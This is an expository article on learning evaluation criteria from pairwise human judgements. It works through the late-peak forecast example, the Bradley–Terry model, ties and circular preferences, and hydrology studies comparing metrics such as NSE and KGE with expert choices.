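# Learning evaluation criteria from pairwise human judgements instead of fixed metrics

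## Fixed metrics, expert judgement and the case for learning a criterion

Evaluation, in modelling and machine learning, means deciding how good a model's output is and which of several models did best. The usual tool is a fixed metric, a formula chosen in advance that scores each candidate without relying on anyone's opinion. A candidate is anything being compared, such as a model's predictions, an image, a text or a classifier. Experts often rank candidates differently from the formula, but they can seldom write down a formula of their own. Some researchers therefore show experts two candidates at a time, record which one they prefer, and infer a rule that reproduces many such choices. This rule, called a learned criterion, can then rank candidates that no expert has looked at.

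An evaluation criterion is any rule that ranks candidates by quality. Most numerical work relies on some version of the rule "the model with the smaller error is better."

### Two formulas, one ranking

Two of the most familiar fixed metrics for numerical predictions are root mean squared error (RMSE) and R-squared. Write yᵢ for the observations, pᵢ for a model's predictions, n for the number of observations and ȳ for their mean. Then

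RMSE = √[ Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)² / n ]

R-squared = 1 − Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

RMSE is in the units of the observations, and 0 is a perfect fit. R-squared compares the model's squared error with the squared error from always predicting the mean, so 1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than the mean, and a negative value is worse. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, recommend R-squared as the standard measure for regression because a value of 0.8 can be interpreted without knowing the data's scale, while an RMSE of 0.7 could come from an excellent model or a poor one.

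That helps a reader compare results across datasets, but on a single set of observations it doesn't change which model scores best, as Chicco and colleagues point out. The denominator in R-squared depends only on the observations, so it is the same for every model, and only the squared error in the numerator varies. RMSE depends on that same squared error, so a model with a lower RMSE always has a higher R-squared, and reporting both gives no extra information about which model is better. Neither does adding the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which hydrologists use to grade models of river flow, because it has the same formula as R-squared.

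The single judgement built into a fixed metric can be open to question. Suppose a quantity is zero over five days except for one peak. Model A predicts the peak a day late, while Model B predicts 2 every day.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | RMSE | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.32 | −1.5 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

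Model A is wrong by 10 on both day three and day four. Its squared errors add up to 200, which gives a mean of 40 and an RMSE of 6.32. Model B is wrong by 8 on day three and by 2 on the other four days. Its squared errors add up to 4 + 4 + 64 + 4 + 4 = 80, which gives a mean of 16 and an RMSE of 4. The squared deviations of the observations from their mean of 2 also add up to 80, so R-squared is 1 − 200/80 = −1.5 for A and 1 − 80/80 = 0 for B.

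B scores better on both metrics, although it contains no peak. A forecast of zero every day would also beat A, with an RMSE of 4.47. A also has the largest average absolute error (4, against 3.2 for B and 2 for the forecast of zero), so squaring the errors does not explain its poor result. Someone who needs warning of peaks may well prefer A, because they would at least learn from it that a peak of about 10 is coming.

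### The double penalty, and what a better formula can do about it

Meteorologists call this effect the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalised twice, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting one that never came, while a forecast with no storm is penalised only once. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain et al., 2025) shows why a model trained on squared error learns to understate variation. Suppose the target and the forecast both vary around zero, with standard deviations 1 and σ, and have correlation ρ. The expected squared error is σ² + 1 − 2σρ, which for a given ρ is smallest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecaster gets the best score by forecasting half the real variation. The error is then 0.75, compared with 1 for a forecast with realistic variation. GraphCast, a machine-learning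 weather model trained on squared error, produced a forecast of winter storm Eunice in February 2022 that was too weak and too smooth three and a half days ahead.

Household electricity forecasting has the same problem. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) describes how a forecast that predicts a peak of the right height and length, but half an hour early, can score worse than a flat line, even though errors at the peaks usually cost far more than errors elsewhere. Energy Systems Catapult, a British energy innovation centre, cites a comparison across hundreds of smart meters in which a flat forecast scored better than a realistic spiky one for 35% of households.

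Someone who can say what is wrong with squared or absolute error can often write a better formula, so these flaws alone don't justify asking people instead. Subich and colleagues, for example, separated the part of squared error that comes from features of the wrong strength from the part that comes from poor correlation with the truth. They changed the formula so that weakening a feature no longer lowers the second part, then retrained GraphCast on the result. Its effective resolution, roughly the finest scale at which it produces realistic variation, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km.

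Such fixes are sometimes only partial. Neighbourhood scores give some credit for a near miss because they compare how often an event is forecast within an area with how often it is observed there. However, *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect* (2026) finds that two such scores still favour more uniform forecasts to some extent.

In other cases a cost can replace the metric. In *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026), a solar producer commits in advance to an amount of energy, and promising too much costs r times as much as promising too little. With r = 3, one forecasting model had a higher RMSE than another but a lower cost. The best commitment under this penalty is the level that output has a 1/(r + 1) chance of falling below, which is the 25th percentile when r = 3, whereas minimising squared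 error moves forecasts towards the mean. The cost measure is simplified and leaves out storage, among other things. But where somebody can price the consequences like this, a panel of judges probably has little to add.

In many cases nobody has written down the cost, and modellers tend to choose a metric by convention. *Metrics that matter* (Wagener, Knoben and colleagues, 2026) informally reviewed 60 hydrological modelling studies and found that most gave little or no reason for their choice of metric. The paper also reports an experiment that tuned 47 river-flow models to ten catchments with each of eight metrics, then checked how well the results reproduced 15 features of the flow. No metric was always best, and the one that did best on high flows was weak on low flows. Choosing a metric therefore means deciding what matters, and a learned criterion is an attempt to base that decision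 on the choices experts make.

### Pairwise judgements and two measures of agreement

A pairwise judgement is a person's choice of the better of two candidates. The person is called an annotator, or an expert if they are qualified in the field. A flood forecaster who looks at the five days above and picks Model A has made a pairwise judgement that contradicts the RMSE ranking.

Researchers often use Spearman correlation to compare a criterion's ranking with that of experts. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks, and it runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. It changes in large steps when there are few candidates. With five, for example, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.9.

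Fleiss' kappa measures how much several annotators agree when sorting the same items into categories, such as "A is better" and "B is better". It is the rate at which pairs of annotators agree minus the rate expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could have. If annotators agree 80% of the time and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

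### The argument in five premises

The case for learning a criterion from pairwise judgements needs all of the following:

1. Fixed metrics leave out things that competent judges count.
2. People can say which of two candidates is better more reliably than they can score one.
3. A single ordering lies behind their answers.
4. What the fitting recovers is that ordering, and not the habits of the people asked.
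5. The ordering holds for cases outside the sample.

The late peak makes the first premise plausible for any one metric. *LLM-based Evaluation Policy Extraction for Ecological Modeling* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an expert prefers the model with the higher RMSE because it follows the peak. *Comparing expert judgement* (Crochemore, Perrin and colleagues, 2015) concluded that none of the numerical criteria it examined could fully replace expert ratings of river-flow curves. It is less clear that a whole set of metrics leaves anything out, since *In Defense of Metrics* (Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) found that existing metrics taken together predict hydrologists' choices about as well as the raw curves do.

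Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found that people made fewer errors when they compared two items directly than when they scored them, even though two scores also imply a comparison. They ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 people who were randomly assigned to either enter numbers or pick the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. Direct comparison had the lower error rate in all seven tasks, including 17% against 46% for distances between cities and 6% against 18% for the areas of circles. People evidently do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. The gaps were smaller for rating advertising taglines (29% against 31%) and the relevance of search results (22% against 27%), where no true answer exists and an "error" is a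 disagreement between annotators. Those two tasks are the closest of the seven to judging quality, so direct comparison may have only a modest advantage there.

Each comparison also carries less information than a score. Shah and colleagues showed that when people score d items, giving n answers with noise of standard deviation σ, the average squared error in an item's estimated quality is dσ²/n. When people compare items instead, the error lies between two multiples of dσ²/n, where σ is now the noise in comparisons and the multiples depend on how widely the items differ in quality. Extra answers therefore reduce the error at the same rate for both methods, and comparing is more accurate only if its noise is low enough. They advise trying both methods first on a few items whose true value is known. This advice is hard to follow when judging quality, because nobody can state the true value.

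Experts show a similar pattern. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists in Chinese painting score 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs, on the same five aspects. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.306 for the scores once converted into comparisons and 0.373 for the direct comparisons. The scoring always came first, so the specialists knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time, compared with 7 for the scoring.

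Comparison also proved more reliable than rating in two smaller fields of application. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators were faster and more consistent when comparing captions than when rating them, though it had only eight annotators. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), on computer-generated gestures to accompany speech, reports a reliability of 0.77 for pairs and 0.62 for ratings. On a stricter measure, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, the same annotators reached only 0.23 and 0.14. In hydrology, by contrast, the experts consulted by Crochemore and colleagues agreed more often when rating models than when comparing them. Comparison is usually the more reliable method, but it can still be quite unreliable.

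If someone prefers A to B and B to C but picks C over A, no ranking reproduces all three choices. This kind of conflict affected between 0.10% and 4.47% of triples for Zhao and colleagues' specialists, compared with the 25% expected from random choices without ties. But even when every annotator is consistent, the majority's preferences may not form a ranking. Suppose one annotator ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

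People can also disagree without anyone being wrong. In the late-peak example, someone who wants to know whether a flood is coming this week has reason to choose Model A, but someone who has to close a gate on the right day does not, because with A they would leave it open on day three and close it on day four. A rule fitted to both people's answers might not reflect either person's preferences.

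Even a perfectly consistent ordering may reflect the annotators more than the candidates. Annotator idiosyncrasy is the part of the judgements that depends on who was asked, or how they were asked, rather than on the quality of what they saw. It can be as simple as a preference for one side of the screen. Zhao and colleagues' specialists chose the painting in position A in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons, and unless the better paintings were more often in that position, some of those choices came from habit. A habit that all the annotators share is especially hard to spot because it raises their agreement as measured by Fleiss' kappa.

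The first premise could be true even if the last one is false. Suppose an expert prefers Model A to Model B, with good reason, because A's peak is the right height. RMSE has then left something out. But many rules would reproduce that one choice, such as preferring the forecast whose highest value is closest to the observed peak, the one that varies more from day to day, or even the one with the larger RMSE. If we add a Model C that predicts 50 on day one and zero afterwards, the peak-height rule still ranks A first. The other two rank C first, and a forecaster who relied on them would raise an alarm on the wrong day for a peak five times too high. More comparisons would expose the bad rules only if they included forecasts that the rules rank differently. If every pair resembles A and B, we can't tell which rule is right, even if the annotators agree completely.

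## How pairwise judgements are turned into a score

Some pairwise judgements in a set contradict one another, so the scoring method gives each candidate one number, chosen to be consistent with as many of the judgements as possible. The usual method assumes that the judgements reflect a single ordering (the third premise), which can be tested by checking whether the method's predictions hold.

### From choices to scores

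In 1927, L. L. Thurstone proposed a model in which each candidate has a hidden quality that an annotator perceives with a normally distributed random error. The error changes from one viewing to the next, and the annotator picks whichever candidate looks better at the time. Choices are nearly unanimous when two candidates differ greatly in quality and close to 50:50 when they differ little, so the amount of disagreement shows how far apart they are.

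The Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, keeps this idea but assumes errors of a slightly different shape (the Gumbel distribution). The difference between two such errors follows the logistic curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives a simple formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(u_A − u_B)

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model back to Zermelo's work in 1929. The probability P that one candidate is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Rearranging the formula shows that this gap is the logarithm of the odds, log[P/(1 − P)]. Gaps add up along a chain of candidates, so the odds multiply.

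To fit the model, take each judgement, find the probability that the model gives to the answer the annotator actually chose, and add up the logarithms. If w_ij is the number of times i beat j, this log-likelihood is

ℓ(u) = Σ w_ij log σ(u_i − u_j), summed over all ordered pairs i, j

The best scores maximise ℓ. With these scores, each candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The formula treats every judgement as independent, so ten answers from one person count as much as one answer from each of ten people. This overstates the evidence if that one person has firm habits of judging.

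### Three candidates, thirty judgements

Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 judgements. If P is the probability that A beats B, the log-likelihood for this pair is 8 log P + 2 log(1 − P), which is largest at P = 0.8, so the estimated gap between their scores is log(8/2) = 1.39. If B beats C in 7 of 10, the gap between them is log(7/3) = 0.85. The two gaps add up to 2.23, so the model predicts that A will beat C about 90% of the time, even though nobody has compared them. Thurstone's version gives nearly the same result, 91%.

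Now suppose annotators do compare A with C, and A wins only 6 of 10. This could be chance. Ten judgements give a poor estimate of a gap, and the prediction inherits the errors of both gaps. An approximate 95% interval for it runs from 54% to 99%, which includes 60%. Fitting the model to all 30 judgements gives a compromise:

| Pair | Observed | Fitted to all 30 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 80% | 67% |
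| B beats C | 70% | 57% |
| A beats C | 60% | 73% |

Each fitted percentage is off by about 13 points, but a misfit at least this large would occur about 13% of the time even if the model were correct. If the same percentages came from 100 judgements per pair, that probability would be below one in 100,000, and chance would no longer be a reasonable explanation. Annotators might instead be weighing different things in different pairs, such as height when comparing A with B and timing when comparing A with C. Or there might be two groups of annotators who rank the items differently, and their pooled answers need not fit any single set of scores.

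A true rate of 60% would still be consistent with the third premise, because most people would prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. But it would violate strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition that the Bradley–Terry model imposes. Under this condition, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates, here 80%. The ranking would still be correct, but the sizes of the gaps would be misleading. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) makes a similar distinction by splitting preferences into a part that scores can explain and a circular part. In this example, the score difference contributes 1.0 to the log-odds of A beating C and the circular part subtracts 0.6, leaving 0.4. The ordering would fail only if the circular part were large enough to make the result negative. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026)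 provides a test of the weaker condition, which concerns only who wins more than half the time.

### Scores built from measured features

One score per candidate says nothing about a candidate that nobody has compared. To rank new ones, the score has to depend on something measurable. The simplest choice is a weighted sum of features, u_i = Σ w_k x_ik, where x_ik is the value of feature k for candidate i. The formula then becomes

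P(i beats j) = σ( Σ w_k (x_ik − x_jk) )

Pairwise judgements can be turned into a score with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, using the differences between items' features as inputs. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) describes how each preference for item i over item j supplies one positive example, x_i − x_j, and one negative example, x_j − x_i, where x_i and x_j are the items' features. It traces the general idea to Tesauro, who in 1989 trained two identical copies of a neural network on pairs and could then use one copy to score single items. Reward models, which come later, use the same arrangement.

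In the late-peak forecast example, Model A's RMSE is 2.32 higher than Model B's, but A gets the height of the peak exactly right while B is 8 too low. Suppose fitting gave a weight of −0.5 to each unit of RMSE and −0.25 to each unit of error in peak height. A's score would then be −1.16 + 2.00 = 0.84 above B's, and about 70% of judgements should favour A. With these weights, one unit of RMSE matters as much as two units of peak error. One pair isn't enough to estimate that ratio, and neither is any number of pairs if the two features always rise and fall together.

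An ordinary logistic regression also has a constant term. Here, if the order of the candidates varies, the constant would measure any tendency to choose the one shown first, regardless of its features. Including it is an easy precaution, given that the painting specialists studied by Zhao and colleagues each chose the painting in position A more than half the time.

Each simpler scoring rule adds an assumption. Fifty candidates form 1,225 pairs, and each pair could have its own win rate. The Bradley–Terry model describes these win rates with 49 score differences, and a weighted sum of five features uses only five weights. The weighted sum needs far fewer judgements, but it will miss anything the features don't measure.

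### What the scores leave open

Adding 10 to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, and therefore the predictions too, so comparisons can't determine a natural zero. Analysts usually set zero at the average score of the candidates in the study, so adding a few terrible candidates would raise the other candidates' scores. The top-scoring candidate may still be bad, because its score only shows how it compares with the others.

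The gap between two candidates' scores depends on how consistently annotators judge as well as on how much the candidates differ in quality. A gap of 1.39 means that annotators choose the higher-scoring candidate 80% of the time. If a less attentive group chose the same candidate 60% of the time, the gap would shrink to 0.41, even though neither candidate had changed.

Sometimes the data can't determine even the gaps between scores. If nobody has compared any candidate in one group with any in another, the two groups have no common scale. And if a candidate wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so its estimate goes to infinity. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 proof that scores are finite exactly when, however one divides the candidates into two groups, a candidate in each group has beaten one in the other. Butler's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates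 in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* treats the same problem when the model also includes ties and order effects. The usual remedy is a penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite, but then the size of an undefeated candidate's lead depends partly on the penalty.

Ratings can set the overall level of the scores, which comparisons leave open. For each group of paintings and each aspect, Zhao and colleagues picked three to six paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, and anchored the scores from comparisons to those ratings. In their Bradley–Terry version, this barely changed the order (the Spearman correlation between the scores with and without the anchors was 0.997), but it changed the scores by an average of 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

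### Ties

The basic model has no place for "they are equally good." A common workaround counts a tie as half a win for each side. The alternative is to give ties a probability of their own, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two ways to do it. Both make ties more likely when scores are close. In the Rao–Kupper model, a preference appears only when the perceived difference exceeds a threshold. In the Davidson model, with strengths π = eᵘ, the chance of a tie is

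P(tie) = ν√(π_i π_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

where ν reflects how willing annotators are to call a tie. If one candidate is four times as strong as the other and ν = 1, the stronger wins 57% of the time, the weaker wins 14% and the rest are ties. The ratio of wins to losses is still 4 to 1. The Rao–Kupper model doesn't preserve that ratio. With a threshold that also makes a third of judgements between equals come out as ties, it predicts 67% wins and 11% losses, or 6 to 1. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Davidson built the model to keep the ratio fixed, whereas Rao and Kupper started from judges whose perception is too blunt to detect small differences.

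Ties are harder to interpret. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes rating systems for chatbots in which a draw pulls two ratings towards each other, as if it were evidence of equal ability. But an annotator may call a tie because both answers are useless, or because telling them apart would take too long. Among Zhao and colleagues' experts, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who used them most agreed least with the rest of the panel, so some of those ties probably reflect the expert more than the paintings.

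### Circular preferences and several criteria

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. The three score gaps u_A − u_B, u_B − u_C and u_C − u_A always add to zero, and here they must also be equal, so each is zero. As *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) points out, the Bradley–Terry model must then predict 50% for every pair, which means complete indifference, even though the actual preferences are strong.

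Some models can represent circular preferences. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe classifiers that take both candidates as input and predict the winner without giving either a score. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) instead extends the Bradley–Terry model to handle them. If a ranking is still needed, the Borda count ranks candidates by the sum of their win rates against all the others. This produces an order, apart from ties, but the order will contradict some of the majority preferences it is based on.

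It is often more useful to ask why the circle arose. One person judging on several criteria can produce a circle, just as three consistent annotators can produce a circular majority. If an expert picks whichever forecast wins on at least two of timing, height and total volume, the three criteria act like three voters, and the expert's choices can form a circle without any mistake. Asking about each criterion separately would reveal three consistent orderings. Someone must then decide how to combine them, whereas with the overall question each expert combined the criteria by a private rule.

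*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) tested a way to combine judgements on several criteria, using simulated self-driving cars. Fifty people compared five driving policies on aggressiveness, predictability, speed, caution and collision risk, as well as overall. Policy C won overall and under all nine sets of weights that the researchers used to combine the criteria. The researchers then specified which combinations of win rates would be acceptable, for example by requiring a higher win rate on collision risk, and computed the "Blackwell winner", the random mixture of policies that came closest to meeting those targets against any opponent.

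With one set of targets, the mixture used policy E 65% of the time and C 31%, and 66% of a second group of 41 people preferred it to C alone. With the other set, 71% preferred C. The successful result had a p-value of 0.03, which is modest evidence given that the researchers tried two mixtures. It suggests that a weighted sum can miss a good compromise. But the outcome depended on targets the researchers chose, and a mixture makes more sense for a car, which can switch between policies, than for a single forecast or picture. For evaluation, the separate questions are probably the more useful part of the method.

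### Comparisons against ratings

The second premise, that people compare more reliably than they score, has mixed support when annotators' effort is considered. In a February 2026 study of image captions, Minni and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network on either average ratings or comparisons, with 9,988 training examples each. They measured success with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The network trained on comparisons reached 0.804 and the one trained on ratings 0.812 (0.800 and 0.811 in the paper's detailed results). However, the researchers derived the comparisons from the average ratings instead of collecting them from annotators. The experiment therefore shows that discarding the size of each difference lowers tau only slightly, but it can't show whether people's own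 comparisons are better data than their ratings.

Their separate test, with eight people and only ten questions per task, addresses that question on a small scale. Rating a caption took 10.16 seconds on average, while comparing two captions took 9.45 seconds when they described different pictures and 9.52 when they described the same one. Pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of the choices implied by their ratings, 95% of the different-picture comparisons and 90% of the same-picture comparisons. The 95% is inflated because the captions in those pairs differed by an average of 2.57 points on the five-point scale, which made most choices obvious. The same-picture pairs differed by only 1.16 points, which is closer to the average difference of about 1.4 among the ten captions that people rated. Setting 90% against 85% therefore looks fairer, and it still favours comparing.

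The time saved by comparing instead of rating depends on the task. Comparing two captions means reading twice as much, but Minni and colleagues cite a study of paintings in which rating took 27 seconds and comparing took 10. That study, *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), found that comparing improved agreement for some raters and reduced it for others.

When a ranking needs many more comparisons than ratings, total time is a better measure than time per answer. Zhao and colleagues found that a ranking from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from the whole panel's comparisons. One expert's ratings reached 0.791 with the whole panel's ratings, and three experts' ratings together reached 0.910. Based on the total hours they report, one expert's comparisons took about 7 hours, while three experts' ratings took less than 1.5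 hours combined. The correlations for comparisons and ratings refer to different panel rankings, so they are not strictly comparable, but ratings seem to give more agreement with the panel per hour of expert time. Comparisons make more sense when few experts are available but each has plenty of time, or when candidates are too close for a five-point scale to separate.

Results are similarly mixed when language models act as judges. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), having two models compare items instead of scoring them raised their agreement with human ratings by up to about four percentage points, but made no difference on some measures. In *LLM-to-Flow Distillation*, De Santi, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) tested three models on peptides, crystals and small molecules with known properties.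 The models' scores were often far from the true values but put the items in roughly the right order. Scoring, ranking a list and sorting into good and bad were all at least as accurate as direct comparison, at lower cost.

The strongest argument for ratings is that they can record how strong a preference is. Suppose one chatbot has slightly better style on nine questions, and another avoids a dangerous error on the tenth. The first wins nine comparisons out of ten, even if everybody would gladly give up the style to avoid the error. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method that uses only comparisons of individual answers can reliably identify the preferred model in such cases. They collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for a better answer, and found that training with these judgements gave better results on later tests than training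 with comparisons alone. The Bradley–Terry model infers a kind of strength from how often people agree, but people can agree unanimously about a trivial difference.

Comparisons may work best as a supplement to true outcomes where those exist. In *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons*, Cao and Bayati (2024) predicted the results of crowdfunding campaigns using a fixed number of questions. Replacing some recorded outcomes with comparisons improved accuracy when outcomes were scarce but reduced it as more became available. The comparisons came from a simulated judge and from language models.

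### Which pairs are worth asking about

First, the comparisons must link all the candidates, preferably through short chains, because errors accumulate along a chain, as they did between A and C. Zhao and colleagues used 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each group of paintings, chosen so that any two paintings were either compared directly or both compared with a third. To check that half the pairs were enough, they had a vision-language model judge all of them. The ranking from 612 pairs had an average Spearman correlation of 0.986 with the ranking from the full set. This is encouraging, though a model's errors may not resemble an expert's.

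Judgements of close pairs provide more information than judgements of lopsided ones. In the Bradley–Terry model, one judgement provides P(1 − P) of information about the gap between two items' scores, where P is the probability that one of them wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time, so nearly three judgements of the lopsided pair are needed to match one of the even pair. Easy pairs like those in the caption study therefore provide fairly little information, despite the high agreement on them.

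Estimating weights requires pairs that force a trade-off. If one forecast has both the lower RMSE and the better peak, almost any sensible weights predict that the judge will choose it. If one has the lower RMSE and the other has the better peak, the choice helps to estimate how much each measure matters relative to the other. A computer can look for such pairs as the answers come in. Cao and Bayati's method repeats a comparison until the answer is reasonably clear, then uses the result to choose the next comparison.

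Some pairs should still be chosen at random. A search guided by the current scores tends to avoid pairs that seem settled, but those pairs could reveal that the scores are badly wrong. Some pairs should also be repeated, because no rule can predict every answer from someone who judges the same pair differently the second time. When Zhao and colleagues showed each expert 30 pairs a second time, the answers matched in 78.3% to 93.3% of cases, depending on the expert.

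## Whether existing metrics already contain the experts' judgement

In the five-day example, RMSE misses something a flood forecaster cares about, but another existing metric might capture it. Metric sufficiency is the claim that a set of existing metrics contains everything predictable about expert judgements. If it is true, experts may still have to weight the metrics, but nobody needs to invent new ones. River modelling is a good field for testing the claim because hydrologists have dozens of metrics and still like to judge a model by its hydrograph, the curve of flow over time.

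### Two metrics that disagree about the late peak

The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which has the same formula as R-squared, dates from 1970. *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (2026) describes how Hoshin Gupta and colleagues split it into three parts in 2009. Write r for the correlation between simulated and observed flow, α for the simulated standard deviation divided by the observed one, and b for the difference between the two means divided by the observed standard deviation. Then

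NSE = 2αr − α² − b²

As with squared error in weather forecasting, understating the variation can improve the score (for a given positive r, NSE is highest when α = r), so models tuned to NSE tend to underestimate flood peaks. Gupta and colleagues proposed the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE) as a remedy:

KGE = 1 − √[ (r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)² ]

Here β is the simulated mean divided by the observed mean. A perfect simulation scores 1 because KGE favours predictions that match the observed mean and spread and correlate perfectly with the observations (*Kling-Gupta linear regression*, 2026). The best α is 1 whatever the correlation, so flattening the simulated curve no longer raises the score.

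A forecast that always gives the mean flow scores 0 on NSE and 1 − √2, or −0.41, on KGE, as *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) notes. (This counts the correlation of a flat line, which is strictly undefined, as zero.) Model B in the five-day example is exactly such a forecast:

| | r | α | β | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (peak a day late) | −0.25 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
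| Model B (flat) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.41 |

NSE ranks the flat forecast first and KGE ranks the late peak first, so KGE already matches the judgement of the forecaster who wanted to know that a peak was coming. But KGE gives a peak of 10 the same score of −0.25 on any wrong day, so distinguishing a peak that comes one day late from one that comes two days early requires a measure of peak timing.

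Hydrologists still argue about NSE and KGE. Williams (2025) recommended switching to RMSE or mean absolute error, because NSE and KGE mix up a model's accuracy with the variability of the river's flow. Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026) replied in *Comment on Williams (2025)* that differences in RMSE between rivers also partly reflect how variable their flows are. That dispute is about comparing results across rivers, whereas an expert judging a pair compares two models of the same river.

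### What a single metric misses

Crochemore and colleagues compared 60 metrics with the judgements of 150 hydrologists from 20 countries. Each hydrologist saw 40 pairs of simulated hydrographs, half chosen for high flows and half for low flows, and said which was closer to the observed curve or that the two were equivalent. The researchers then used each metric to make the same choices. These rarely matched the experts' choices more than 60% of the time, even though the researchers had picked each metric's threshold for "equivalent" to fit these same answers.

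The best metric also depended on the expert, and almost all of the 60 were the closest match for at least one. The Hydrograph Matching Algorithm was one of the few that did well on both high and low flows. It imitates visual comparison by measuring how much imaginary elastic bands would have to stretch to join the two curves. The experts nearly all agreed on some pairs, with 147 of the 150 choosing the same model, but split almost evenly among the three answers on others.

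The tuning experiment by Wagener and colleagues involved no experts, but it supports the same conclusion because no metric was always best. The choice of metric clearly affected eight of the 15 flow features. Tuning to KGE gave the most accurate high flows. Tuning to log NSE, which applies NSE to the logarithm of the flow to give low flows more weight, reproduced the size of low flows fairly well but had the largest overall error of the eight metrics. An expert who cares about several of these features therefore has reason to disagree with any one metric. The experiment doesn't show whether a combination of metrics would satisfy that expert.

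### A blind test with 622 participants

Gauch and colleagues investigated that question through a public website, where participants saw a river's observed flow over two years alongside two simulations labelled only "Model 1" and "Model 2". Participants could choose the simulation that better matched the observations, or rate the two as equally good or equally bad. The researchers asked them to focus on overall flow, high flow or low flow, and changed the focus after every five comparisons. Between March and July 2022, 622 people gave 14,586 ratings. Two-thirds of them worked in academia, and the researchers recruited mainly through Twitter and email, so it is unclear how well the participants represent hydrologists in general.

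The simulations came from 13 models in an earlier contest on 141 river basins around the Great Lakes. One model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for time series, trained on all the basins together. The other 12 were traditional hydrological models, seven tuned to each river separately and five to whole regions.

| | Wins, overall flow | Wins, high flow | Wins, low flow | Median KGE |
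|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 87% | 81% | 90% | 0.82 |
| Seven models tuned by river | 49–68% | 53–64% | 42–69% | 0.74–0.79 |
| Five models tuned by region | 22–36% | 22–37% | 18–50% | 0.45–0.62 |

Excluding ties, the LSTM won 86% of its comparisons across all three tasks, and the next best model, GR4J, won 67%.

Three of the study's nine authors (Gauch, Klotz and Kratzert) built the winning LSTM. Another, Hochreiter, co-invented that type of network, and a fifth, Gupta, co-developed KGE. But two others, Mai and Tolson, built or helped to build five of the losing models. The models' names were also hidden, so favouritism is unlikely to explain such a wide margin unless many participants could recognise an LSTM by its curve.

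The experts' ranking of the models is similar to the KGE ranking. The Spearman correlation between the models' win rates for overall flow and their median KGE, calculated from the published figures, is 0.88. But most of that agreement comes from the large gaps between the three groups of models. Among the seven models tuned by river, the correlation is only 0.21. GR4J has the lowest KGE of the seven but the second-highest win rate. The seven KGE scores are so close that this disagreement may not mean much, but an expert's opinion would also be most useful when scores are close.

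### How far the participants agreed

In a second round, the researchers collected 589 more ratings from 32 people on a smaller set of comparisons to measure how often raters agreed. Two ratings of the same comparison matched 43% of the time on average. Random answers, with the four options chosen as often as they were in this round, would have matched about 29% of the time, so the observed agreement corresponds to a Fleiss' kappa of roughly 0.2. The majority vote of a panel matched a further rating 51% of the time, but this figure is based on only 345 ratings and has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

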